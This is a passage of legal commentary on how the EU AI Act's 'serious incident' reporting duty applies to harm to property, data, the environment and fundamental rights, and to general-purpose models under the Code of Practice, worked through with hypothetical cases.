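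In the last row, the result depends on what counts as "the property". The heating plant is a total loss, so a provider that treated the plant as the property would report the explosion, while one that treated the whole building as the property would not. EU law's definition of critical infrastructure expressly includes parts of an asset, but the Commission does not say whether the same applies to property.

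Footnote 7 of the draft, on the scale and monetary value of harm, is general enough to apply to property, but it only partly settles when such harm is serious. A provider could cite the footnote as a reason not to report damage to one €20 umbrella, because the harm is small in both scale and value. However, the footnote is in tension with paragraph 27, under which the amount of damage is "not decisive".

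The footnote is a weaker argument for counting the damage to the building as serious, because considerations that apply "generally" can't easily override a minimum that applies "in any case". A better argument is that the minimum applies only to the item on economic impact, where the Commission placed it. The other four items could then make the harm serious on their own, for example because thirty small firms in the building lost two months of trade. The Act also supports this reading, since most people would call €400,000 of damage serious harm to property, and guidance cannot narrow the Act.

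Scale matters most when a fault causes many small losses. If a faulty software update damages the brakes of 2,000 lifts and each repair costs €600, the total is €1.2 million, but each repair is only 1% of the price of a €60,000 lift. An authority would surely want to know about such an update, and adding up the losses is easier to justify here than with health because limb (d) refers simply to "property", which can include many people's belongings.

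AFME cited the 5% figure as an example of the objective criteria it wanted for fundamental rights. The figure is objective, but it measures damage as a share of what the owner paid rather than by the size of the loss. Fixed amounts would be just as objective. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products disregarded property damage below about €500, a threshold that would exclude the umbrella. The Seveso III Directive on industrial accidents requires member states to notify the Commission of accidents that cause at least €2 million of damage inside a plant or €500,000 outside it. The Commission could choose an amount between €500 and €500,000 and keep cultural value and livelihoods as reasons to report smaller losses.

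### Are data, money and intellectual property "property"?

Suppose exam-scoring software, a high-risk system, malfunctions and erases the only copies of 900 students' film projects. The students lose months of work, but no physical object is damaged. It is unclear from the Act and the draft guidance whether this counts as harm to property.

The Commission seems to have had physical things in mind, since its criteria refer to the "substance" of the property, its purchase price and the surrounding area. The students never bought their films, so there is no purchase price from which to calculate 5%. The language versions of the Act are equally authentic but support different readings. The German text uses *Sachschäden*, which normally means damage to physical objects, while the French *biens* can include intangible assets. Article 17 of the Charter, on the right to property, also protects intellectual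 property.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, entitles people to compensation for damage from defective products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Article 6 of the consolidated text lists property damage and the "destruction or corruption of data" separately. If the students had no other way to recover their films, they could claim the cost of restoring them.

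A provider could use this against the students. The legislators adopted both laws in 2024 and listed data separately from property in the directive. Limb (d) has no separate entry for data, which suggests that it leaves data out. But the two laws have different aims. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes partly to avoid too many lawsuits, and a duty to report only serious incidents does not create that risk. The recitals also describe data as an intangible asset of growing value, which supports treating its loss like the loss of a physical object.

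The directive's limits would also be useful under the AI Act. If the school can restore the films from a backup at no cost, the students have not necessarily suffered a material loss. The recitals also distinguish destroying data from leaking it. A leak can do more harm than a deletion, but it harms people's privacy and leaves the data intact.

Lost money fits limb (d) less well. If a credit-scoring error costs a borrower €6,000 in extra interest, the borrower suffers what lawyers call pure economic loss, a financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. The directive does not provide compensation for such a loss on its own. If limb (d) covered it, providers would have to consider whether to report many ordinary scoring errors, and the Commission's criteria would not help them decide, because money has no purchase price and cannot be restored to an earlier state.

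Theft raises a different problem, since the Act requires harm *to* property and a stolen bicycle may be undamaged. One can reasonably read "harm to property" as including the owner's loss. On that reading, money taken from an account is a stronger case than the extra interest in the previous example, because nobody took an asset from the borrower.

A company whose source code is copied still has the code, but the code may lose much of its value, and a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public. The OECD's definition of an incident puts intellectual property under violations of rights, not harm to property. Under that approach, copied code would fall outside limb (d) and could count only under limb (c).

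| Loss | Covered by the Product Liability Directive? | Covered by limb (d)? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's furniture burns | Yes | Yes, if serious |
| A company's machine burns | No | Yes, if serious |
| Software destroys private files with no backup | Yes | Unresolved, but with good arguments for it |
| Software destroys a company's files with no backup | No | Unresolved, with the same arguments |
| A wrong credit score raises someone's interest payments | No | Unresolved, but unlikely |
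| Someone copies a company's source code | No | Unresolved, with the OECD's wording against it |

The better view is that limb (d) covers data that nobody can restore. Losing such data is as permanent as losing furniture in a fire, and authorities have the same reason to learn about software that causes either loss. But this argument relies on the purpose of the reporting duty, and the Commission could remove the doubt with one sentence in the final guidance.

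### The environmental criteria

For the environment, the Commission borrows from two other laws. The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), the Environmental Liability Directive, makes businesses pay to prevent and repair certain environmental damage. It covers three kinds:

- Damage to protected species and natural habitats, if it has significant adverse effects on their conservation status.
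- Damage to water, if it significantly harms the water's ecological, chemical or quantitative status.
- Contamination of land, if it creates a significant risk to human health.

The Commission mentions all three kinds but leaves out the word "significant". Without it, any measurable harm to a river would qualify.

*Directive (EU) 2024/1203 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Environmental Crime Directive, requires member states to punish serious pollution and similar conduct. The Commission takes four considerations from it: the baseline condition of the affected environment, how long the damage lasts, its extent, and whether it is reversible. The Commission cites Article 3(5) for these, but that paragraph lets member states create additional offences. The considerations are in Article 3(6), where they help to decide whether damage is "substantial", not whether it is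 "serious".

The choice of word matters because the directive has two levels of damage. Substantial damage can be enough for an ordinary offence, but for the more severely punished "qualified" offences it must also be widespread and either irreversible or long-lasting. The Commission refers to both levels without choosing one. The lower level fits the Act better, because the legislators wrote "irreversible" into limb (b) and left it out of limb (d). A release that leaves a river without fish for three years can therefore be serious even though the fish will return.

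The Commission adds two examples of its own, "contamination of environmental resources" and "disruption of natural ecosystems". Neither has a threshold, so spilling a litre of diesel on a lawn would technically be contamination. The list ends with an ellipsis in square brackets. The Commission said in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* that it would develop the incident guidance in 2026, so it may still complete the list.

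### Untreated wastewater in a river

A sewage works serves a town of 48,000 people. On a dry day, its AI control system misinterprets a sensor reading as a sign that a storm is flooding the works and opens the bypass. About 3,000 cubic metres of untreated sewage flow into a small river before an engineer closes the bypass ten hours later. The oxygen level drops and most fish die along a six-kilometre stretch. The water is clean again after a week, but the fish stock takes three years to recover.

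Under the European Union's Environmental Liability Directive, the *baseline condition* is the state the river would have been in without the damage. Here that was a clean river with plenty of fish, so the damage is large. If a real storm had forced the works to release 2,000 cubic metres anyway, only the effect of the other 1,000 would count. The Commission's but-for test for causation uses the same comparison.

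The water recovers in a week and the fish in three years. The longer period is the better guide to *duration* because the directive covers the ecological status of water as well as its chemical status. The *extent* is six kilometres, which is below the threshold in the Seveso III Directive. That directive requires member states to notify the Commission of an industrial accident if it causes significant or long-term damage to at least ten kilometres of river. The damage is *reversible*, which counts against seriousness but does not rule it out.

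On balance this is serious harm, though a provider could argue otherwise. The argument for serious harm would be much stronger if the sewage had also killed a colony of freshwater pearl mussels, a protected species that breeds slowly and can live for a century. If the same volume had gone into a large, already polluted estuary and the tide had diluted it within hours, the argument would be much weaker, because there might be no measurable damage to report even though the software had made the same mistake.

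The Commission treats environmental protection as a collective interest. A release in a border region that broke EU law protecting that interest and harmed residents of at least two other member states could therefore be a widespread infringement as well as a serious incident, and the reporting deadline could fall from 15 days to two.

However, the provider may not have to report the dead fish. Annex III covers safety components in the *supply* of water, whereas a sewage works removes wastewater. Even if "supply" includes wastewater, the Commission's exemption for infrastructure AI would cover the dead fish, unless a court limits it to providers that have an equivalent reporting duty themselves.

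### The energy and water that AI uses

Data centres use electricity and often cooling water, and both uses can harm the environment. This harm is hard to fit under Article 3(49) because the definition requires an "incident or malfunctioning". The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A data centre that draws as much groundwater as its owner planned has not deviated in this way, and it has not malfunctioned either.

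Even if "incident" includes harm from normal operation, a single AI system may not count as the cause of environmental harm. Suppose a data centre takes a million cubic metres of water a year from an aquifer, and a recruitment tool that runs there accounts for 200 cubic metres. If the aquifer runs low, it would have done so without the tool. No single system is a cause under the but-for test, although all of them together may be. The same is true of greenhouse gas emissions, where each system's share is smaller still. The European Union recognised a similar problem in the recitals of the Environmental Liability Directive, which describe liability as unsuitable for diffuse pollution that nobody can trace to particular polluters.

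Other rules fit resource use better. Under Article 3(2) of the Environmental Crime Directive, taking surface water or groundwater can be an offence if it is unlawful and causes substantial damage. That rule applies to whoever takes the water, usually the data centre's operator rather than the company whose software runs there. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

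Recital 55 of the Act gives systems that monitor water pressure in cloud computing centres as an example of safety components. If such a system malfunctioned and missed a burst pipe, and thousands of litres of coolant poisoned a lake, the damage would be measurable and traceable to the malfunction.

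## Which infringements of fundamental rights count?

Limb (c) requires a provider to judge whether somebody has broken the law, whereas it can usually establish physical facts such as a poisoned lake or a burnt-out transformer. The limb covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" and does not specify how serious the infringement must be, but the Commission wants providers to report only significant infringements on a large scale. This threshold matters because the Commission thinks limb (c) is the only limb that applies to many medical, financial and infrastructure systems.

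### Which laws qualify

Limb (c) requires that somebody breached an obligation, so an unfair result alone is not enough. The Charter lists the EU's fundamental rights, but it mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The obligations of a private employer or bank usually come from more specific laws.

The equality directives are the clearest example. They ban discrimination at work on grounds of sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but for goods and services they cover only sex and ethnic origin. Directives bind governments, which write the bans into national law, so an employer that discriminates technically breaches national law. That should not take the case outside limb (c), because the obligation still comes from the EU. A draft official note on Article 77, which uses almost the same phrase as limb (c), treats national implementing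 laws as central. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter from the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, welcomes this and asks for the note to name equality law and data protection law.

Data protection law also qualifies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) states in its first article that it protects fundamental rights, and the Law Enforcement Directive has similar rules for the police. A recital in the final Act names both equality bodies and data protection authorities as supervisors of this kind of law (Equinet, 2023, quotes it from the Council's version). In one of the Commission's examples, an insurance tool infers from pharmacy purchases that customers may have a hereditary condition, and raises their premiums without their consent. The equality directives do not cover genetic traits, so this would mainly infringe data protection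 law.

Some parts of the AI Act itself, such as the ban on social scoring, protect fundamental rights. Others, such as the duty to put a CE mark on a product, are closer to paperwork. A missing CE mark would rarely count anyway, because limb (c) requires an incident or malfunction that *leads to* the infringement, and a malfunction does not cause the mark to be missing.

Some of the Commission's examples are harder to match with an obligation. Load-shedding software that cuts power to poorer areas discriminates by income, and the equality directives do not mention income. EU electricity law forbids network operators to discriminate between classes of users, but mainly to protect competition. An obligation is easier to find if most people in the poorer area belong to one ethnic group. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six to seven metres above the ground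 in a mainly Roma district. The Court of Justice held that even a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination.

### Before a court has ruled

The legislators can't have expected a provider to wait for a judgment before reporting, because discrimination cases can take years and the provider has at most 15 days to report. Article 77(3) supports this. It lets rights authorities request tests of a system when the documentation does not show whether an infringement has occurred, and they would have little need for such tests if every report followed an official finding.

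Neither the Act nor the draft guidance settles how sure a provider must be that an infringement has occurred. Article 73(2) refers to a "reasonable likelihood", but only of the causal link. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for warehouse jobs. The gap may be lawful, because the equality directives allow an employer to use a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group if the criterion is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If the work involves lifting 25 kg all day, a strength requirement might pass that test. The provider can see the gap in its data, but it would need the employer to tell it what the job involves.

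Equality law already has a rule for this kind of uncertainty. In court, claimants only have to establish facts from which discrimination may be presumed, and the employer must then prove that there was none. The Commission could use the same standard for reporting. The gap of 20 percentage points would then be enough for an initial report, unless the provider already knew of a good reason for it. The employer's justification could follow in the complete report.

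Providers have a commercial reason to prefer a stricter standard. The obligation often binds the provider's customer, such as an employer or a bank, so a report under limb (c) can amount to telling an authority that the customer has broken the law. In credit scoring, the provider itself may be at fault. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

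The provider may also lack the data, since many employers never ask applicants about their ethnicity. The Omnibus should help a little because, according to Orrick, it extends the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias.

### The large-scale threshold

In paragraphs 23 to 26 of the draft guidance, the European Commission links "fundamental rights" to the Charter and acknowledges that limb (c), unlike the others, lacks the word "serious". It argues that the limb is narrow all the same, because Article 73 covers only serious incidents. Its conclusion is that providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". It gives three examples:

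- A recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.
- A credit-scoring system excludes certain categories of people, such as those with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods.
- A biometric identification system frequently misidentifies people of different "ethical background", presumably a slip for "ethnic".

None of the examples includes a number. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) takes the passage to mean that one-off or minor violations are not reportable, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) likewise treats large scale as a condition.

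There is a good case for some threshold. Article 3(49) defines the term "serious incident", and a court may consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term when the definition is unclear. Without a threshold, limb (c) would also cover trivial events. If a recruitment tool's deletion function fails and the tool keeps one applicant's CV a day too long, a malfunction has led to a breach of the GDPR. If software that assigns shifts by performance gives one worker ten minutes less than the required eleven hours of rest between shifts, it has led to a breach of EU working-time law, which protects a Charter right. Each report would oblige the market surveillance authority to act. The Commission's argument that authorities need a filter is convincing for cases like these.

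The main argument against requiring an infringement to be serious is the wording of the Act. The legislators put "serious" in limbs (a), (b) and (d) but left it out of limb (c). They also left it out for deaths, presumably because every death is serious, and they may have thought the same about infringements of fundamental rights. The drafting history suggests that the omission was an oversight, but courts interpret the text that the legislators adopted, and the Commission's guidance cannot add a condition to it.

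There is also a gap in the Commission's narrow reading of "intended to protect fundamental rights", because that phrase describes which *laws* count. A narrow reading would exclude some laws, such as those that protect rights only incidentally, but it would not exclude a small breach of a law that clearly counts.

Even if the definition is read as covering only serious infringements, an infringement can be serious when it affects only one person. The OECD's definition, with which the Commission wants to align the Act, refers to "a serious violation" in the singular. Large-scale violations also tend to look like individual ones at first. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, many families knew only about their own case for years, although the tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly with the help of a risk model that used nationality.

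The Commission can therefore defend requiring the interference to be significant, although a strict reader would reject even that. The requirement that it also be on a large scale has much weaker support. Either severity or scale should be enough to make an infringement serious, so replacing "significantly interfere on a large scale" with "interfere severely or on a large scale" would fix most of the problem.

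### Responses from industry and rights organisations

Industry groups criticised the threshold in the consultation. AFME answered "no" when the Commission asked whether it agreed with the examples under limb (c). It complained that the omission of the word "serious" creates ambiguity, and that paragraph 26 requires a large scale while other passages seem to include single incidents. AFME is right about the inconsistency, because the Commission's example of indirect causation in paragraph 13 is one person who is refused one loan. AFME also wanted objective criteria for scale and asked whether the threshold applies to deployers as well. BSA asked the Commission to be proportionate in deciding what counts as a serious incident, which is closer to the Commission's own position. More generally, DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of vague and undefined terms in the definition.

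AFME's other, much broader demand is an exemption for rights infringements that the GDPR already covers. It argues that reports under limb (c) would duplicate reports under data protection law. Article 73(9) rules this out, since it keeps limb (c) for providers that already report elsewhere. AFME is also mostly wrong about the duplication. Companies must notify a data protection authority of a *personal data breach*, which means a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data, for example. Software that rejects women does not breach data security, so there is usually no other report to duplicate. The reports do overlap in some cases, such as when an accident corrupts clients' records and the scoring system then treats those clients unfairly.

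Several rights organisations defended incident reporting in parallel debates about simplifying EU digital law. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, opposes a proposal by the tech trade association ITI to merge Article 73 reports with GDPR notifications. Liberties wants providers to report to every relevant regulator themselves instead of relying on regulators to pass the information on. This means some extra work for providers, but it avoids the risk that a report about discrimination stays with an authority that mainly deals with data security.

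The equality bodies and human rights institutions focused on their own access to information. IHREC wrote to the Irish government about Article 77 and the Omnibus, and reported that its European networks shared its concerns about the Omnibus. *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) expands on the reply that researchers at the AI Accountability Lab submitted, because the Commission's form allowed so few characters. Such a limit is a drawback when defining a serious violation of someone's rights.

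### One wrongful arrest

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a still from a shoplifting video. They held him for about 30 hours. If the same thing happened in an EU country after the high-risk rules take effect, searching a database for the suspect's face would be a high-risk use under Annex III.

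The wrong match is a misclassification but not yet an infringement. Police can lawfully arrest an innocent person if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion, so whether the arrest infringed the man's rights depends on what the officers did with the match. Article 26(10) of the Act forbids the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of such a search. If nobody compared the two photos or checked where the man was at the time, the arrest breaches that rule.

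Under the wording of limb (c), the provider must then report the arrest, since it would not have happened without the wrong match. Under the draft guidance, the provider would not have to report it. The interference is significant, because the man lost his liberty for more than a day, but he is one person, and the Commission's biometric example concerns a system that *frequently* misidentifies people.

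The result would change if an officer broke the man's wrist during the arrest, because an injury to one person can be serious harm under limb (a). It is hard to see why an authority should be told about the broken wrist but not about the 30 hours he spent in a cell.

The threshold works even less well when the software has many users. If 40 police forces use it and each wrongly arrests one person a year because of it, the provider has a large-scale problem, but each force sees only one case. A force that applies the threshold to its own experience has no serious incident to pass on, so the provider may never learn of the arrests. The Commission could answer AFME's question about deployers by asking them to pass on every significant infringement and leaving the assessment of scale to the provider, which can add up the cases.

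### 2,000 rejected applicants

A retail chain uses recruitment software to sort applications. The software has learned to mark down people from a few postcodes where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. It rejects 2,000 of the 2,500 applicants from those postcodes (80%), compared with 50% of applicants from elsewhere, whose qualifications are similar on average.

The provider would have to report this on any reading. A postcode looks neutral, but using it here puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage, which is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. A shop might have a reason to prefer staff who live nearby, but that would not explain penalising only these postcodes.

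Causation is also simpler than in the medical cases, because the harm on the Act's list is the infringement itself, so nobody has to prove who would have got a job. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice found that an employer's public statement that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin was discrimination, even without an identifiable victim.

The number of people affected depends on whether one counts everyone the software rejected or only those rejected because of the penalty. If the software had rejected 50% of the applicants from these postcodes, it would have turned away 1,250 instead of 2,000, so the penalty seems to have kept about 750 people off the shortlist. The other 1,250 would probably have failed anyway, although the software judged them by the same unlawful criterion. Both 750 and 2,000 are large numbers. They should also count as large if two million people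 applied, because a rejected applicant loses just as much when the employer is big.

But suppose 60 small firms use the same software, and each turns away 12 people because of their postcode. That makes 720 people, almost as many as at the retail chain, but no firm sees more than 12 of them. One product caused all 720 rejections, so the provider should count them together.

The table compares three ways of reading limb (c). Each case assumes that an AI malfunction led to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

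| Case | Any infringement (the Act's wording) | Significant infringements | Significant and large-scale infringements (draft guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruitment tool keeps one CV a day too long | Report | No report | No report |
| It keeps 50,000 CVs a day too long | Report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| A man spends 30 hours in a cell because of a wrong match | Report | Report | No report |
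| A family wrongly loses its benefits for four months | Report | Report | No report |
| Recruitment software turns away 12 people at one firm because of a proxy for ethnicity | Report | Report | Unclear |
| It rejects 2,000 people in the same way | Report | Report | Report |

The middle reading gives the most sensible results. It requires the wrongful arrest and the lost benefits to be reported to the authorities, but not the late deletions.

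### Widespread infringements

The shorter two-day deadline applies if an infringement is "widespread". Article 3(61) defines this as an act or omission contrary to EU law protecting people's interests, in two situations:

- It has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it took place or where the company responsible is based.
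- It harms, or is likely to harm, collective interests in at least three member states at the same time, the same operator is responsible, and the cases have common features, such as the same unlawful practice.

The legislators adapted this definition from a 2017 regulation on consumer protection, which joins the two situations with "or". The AI Act leaves out the "or", but the situations make most sense as alternatives there too.

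The infringement is not widespread if the provider of the recruitment software is based in Ireland and all 2,000 applicants live there, but it probably is if the software also rejects people in France and Belgium because of their postcode. The European Commission describes a collective interest as one that a group of people share, and gives environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples. Equal access to jobs is not among the examples, but it fits that description.

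The Commission also requires a widespread infringement to be a serious incident before the two-day deadline applies. This is the better reading, because Article 73(3) only sets a deadline for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 only requires reports of serious incidents. If a provider misleads customers in five countries about its software's accuracy, the infringement may be widespread, but the provider has no serious incident to report unless the software also leads to one of the four harms. Some wording does suggest that a widespread infringement could be reportable by itself. Article 73(3) sets the deadline for "a widespread infringement or a serious incident" under limb (b), and in paragraph 4 of its draft, the Commission writes that Article 73 applies to serious incidents "and widespread infringements".

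This structure counts against the large-scale threshold in limb (c). The legislators defined cross-border scale separately and made it a reason for a shorter deadline. If limb (c) covered only large-scale infringements, many of those involving software sold across Europe would also be widespread, and the 15-day deadline would mostly apply to infringements within one or two countries. It is more natural to give providers 15 days for an ordinary infringement and two days for one that spreads across borders.

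In a discrimination case, the provider may have to ask several employers for data, so it will often have to submit an incomplete report first.

### How rights authorities find out

Market surveillance authorities often specialise in products, so many have little experience with discrimination law. When one receives a report under limb (c), Article 73(7) therefore requires it to inform the authorities listed under Article 77, which are national bodies that supervise or enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Ireland has designated nine, including IHREC. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025), one of the Dutch authorities, has published an overview of rights protection in the Act to help regulators.

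Article 73(7) contains no deadline in days, only the words "upon receiving". IHREC wants market surveillance authorities to pass on the notification the same or next working day and send further details later. It also wants them to refer possible risks before they have decided whether anyone broke the rules. Both requests are reasonable, because these authorities must take their own measures within seven days and may need advice on discrimination law before then.

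The rights authority can then ask for documents about the system. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, explains that the Act gave these bodies special powers because AI systems are opaque, complex and often used across borders. The Omnibus has changed how these powers work. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Rights authorities now request information from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

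IHREC had warned that this would make the market surveillance authority a gatekeeper and cause delays. The final text partly addresses the concern by requiring access "without undue delay" and leaving the rights authorities' other powers intact. An equality body that can demand documents from an employer under national law can still do so, but a body without such powers depends on how quickly the market surveillance authority acts.

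If the documents do not show whether an infringement occurred, the rights authority can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. The market surveillance authority must then closely involve the rights authority in them. IHREC considers documents insufficient if, for example, they lack error rates by protected characteristic. In the arrest case, such figures could show whether the software misidentifies Black men more often than white men, which nobody can tell from one wrong match.

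Article 73(7) applies, with the necessary changes, to systems that the AI Office supervises alone. The AI Office should therefore inform the rights authorities, but the Act does not specify which country's authorities. The AI Office must also send the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If an Irish-based company's recruitment assistant rejects applicants in Poland, that authority is in Ireland, so the Polish equality body may depend on the AI Office for the information.

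The large-scale threshold affects all of this because Article 73(7) applies only once somebody has reported an incident. A market surveillance authority must also inform the rights authorities if it identifies a risk to fundamental rights while evaluating a system, but it first needs a reason to evaluate that system. Victims can complain to a data protection authority or an equality body themselves if they know that something went wrong, as a man who has spent 30 hours in a cell does. A job applicant rejected because of a postcode usually doesn't know that this was the reason.

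## How does the definition apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk?

For example, a company might sell a study app built on another firm's general-purpose model. The model might give a 15-year-old wrong instructions for a chemistry experiment at home, and the fumes might permanently damage her lungs. Helping pupils to revise is not a high-risk use, so Article 73 does not require the app company to report the injury. But if the model has systemic risk, its developer may have to report the injury under Article 55(1)(c), which applies whatever people use the model for.

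If a teenager in Europe died in circumstances like Adam Raine's after using a general chatbot, Article 73 would not apply, but the chatbot's developer would have to consider whether its model had led to the death and, if so, report it to the AI Office. The duty for models therefore covers some incidents that the duty for high-risk systems does not. Its weakness is that legislators never adapted the definition of a serious incident to models, which are not AI systems. Article 3(49) requires "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system".

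### A duty for models and a definition for systems

Under recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A study app, for example, is a system, and the model inside it is a component that other companies may also have built into a tax adviser and a translation tool. The definitions in Article 3 apply to the whole Act, and Article 55 uses the term "serious incidents" without changing its meaning.

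On a literal reading, a model provider has to report only serious incidents with AI systems that contain its model. This would work in many cases, because most people use a model through some product. The girl's injury would count because the app malfunctioned. But the literal reading leaves out events that involve a model but no system, such as the theft of a model's files from its developer's servers. Under this reading, if one faulty update made the same model unsafe in 500 apps, the developer would also have to look for the problem app by app, even though the fault is in the model.

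Under Recital 115 of the Act, the provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A model in development may not yet be part of any product, so the word "development" suggests that the legislators had more than finished products in mind. Still, a recital only helps to interpret the Act and cannot change a definition.

The European Commission does not fill this gap in its draft guidance on Article 73. In paragraph 50, it refers model providers to its July 2025 guidelines for how it applies the term to them.

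### The Commission's interpretation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the term in a single paragraph, paragraph 103, which replaces "AI system" with "general-purpose AI model" and keeps the rest of the definition. An incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model is therefore a serious incident if it directly or indirectly causes one of the harms in limbs (a) to (d). The Commission also considers that the reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches, apparently even if they lead to none of the four harms.

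Replacing "system" with "model" is easy to defend. Article 55 binds only model providers, and it would be odd if they had to report a fault only after it appeared in someone's product. Adding cybersecurity breaches has a weaker basis in the Act.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. They are also final, unlike the draft guidance on Article 73. A model provider that ignores paragraph 103 therefore risks a fine from the Commission and would be relying on the Court of Justice to reject the Commission's interpretation.

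Paragraph 103 does not define "serious" harm or "irreversible" disruption. Providers can use the criteria in the draft guidance, but those officially apply only to high-risk systems. That restriction matters most for limb (c). In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted child murderer. If that breached the duty under data protection law to keep personal data accurate, it meets limb (c) as written, because the limb does not require a serious infringement. The Commission's large-scale threshold would exclude a single case like this, but it comes from guidance that does not apply to models. A model with hundreds of millions of users probably produces false statements about real people every day, so some threshold is even more necessary for such models than for recruitment software.

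The guidelines also affect which models the duty covers and from when. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as one model with one lifecycle. That lifecycle starts before the model goes on sale, which matters for the Hugging Face breach. Treating versions as one model can also postpone the duty, because the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models to their whole lifecycle. A new version released in spring 2026 may therefore not have to comply yet if it comes from the same pre-training run as a version that was on sale in early 2025.

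### How a model provider finds out

Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* expands Article 55(1)(c), which is one sentence long, into a procedure for companies that have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Independent experts wrote the Code in working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake.

A model's developer often has no direct contact with the people harmed. The girl's parents would probably complain to the app company, and the Act does not require that company to tell the developer. Even when Article 73 applies, the reports go to authorities, not to the developer.

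Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents themselves. They must consider monitoring methods such as user feedback and reporting forms, and must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, app companies and others about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or the AI Office.

Signatories need to start keeping records before an incident happens. According to recital (j) of the Code, the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident. If a developer deletes its conversation logs after 30 days and hears of the girl's injury after 90, it may never find out what its model told her.

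### What the report must contain

Measure 9.2 lists nine items, which signatories must report to the best of their knowledge:

1. When the incident began and ended.
2. The harm, and who suffered it.
3. The chain of events that led to it.
4. The model involved.
5. The available material on the model's involvement.
6. What the company has done or intends to do about it.
7. What, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.
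8. A root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or that somebody got around.
9. Patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only the first seven items. If a company does not know something yet, it has to record that. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

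In the study app case, the eighth item would include the girl's question and the model's answer. The ninth might show that 40 other users received the same dangerous instructions and did not follow them. The authorities would learn of these near misses only because the girl was hurt. Like Article 73, Commitment 9 does not require a separate report on a near miss.

The Code does give the AI Office another source of information. Before launch, signatories must write a Model Report that explains, among other things, why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds, and it lists near misses as an example of such grounds. The near miss can involve a similar model from another company. The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days after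 the report is approved. If the developer noticed the 40 answers before anyone was hurt, it might have to reassess the model and tell the AI Office. But it could also conclude that 40 bad answers among billions do not undermine its justification, and then it would not notify the AI Office.

### Deadlines and follow-up reports

Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for each kind of harm, save in exceptional circumstances.

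| Harm | Limb of Article 3(49) | Difference in the Code's wording | Initial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | (b) | None | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | None | Additional category | 5 days |
| Death of a person | (a) | None | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | (a) | Adds "mental and/or physical" | 15 days |
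| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | (c) | None | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | (d) | None | 15 days |

The Code has no separate deadline for widespread infringements. Once the Article 73 reporting duty takes effect, a recruitment company whose software discriminates in five countries will have two days to report it. The developer of the underlying model has 15 days under the Code, although the model may be causing the same discrimination in other companies' products.

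The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's *involvement* in the incident. This is clearer than Article 73, which leaves it uncertain what a provider must know to be "aware" of a serious incident. A developer that reads about a death on 5 March, but learns only on 20 March that the app involved runs on its model, has until 30 March to report it.

A company may know early on that its model was involved in an incident but not whether the model caused the harm. Signatories must report if they suspect a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". If that suspicion arises on day 14 after a death, the company has already missed the ten-day deadline, which runs from when it learned of its model's involvement. The company could argue that the circumstances were exceptional, but it would be safer to send an initial report within the ten days and note that the cause is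 still unclear.

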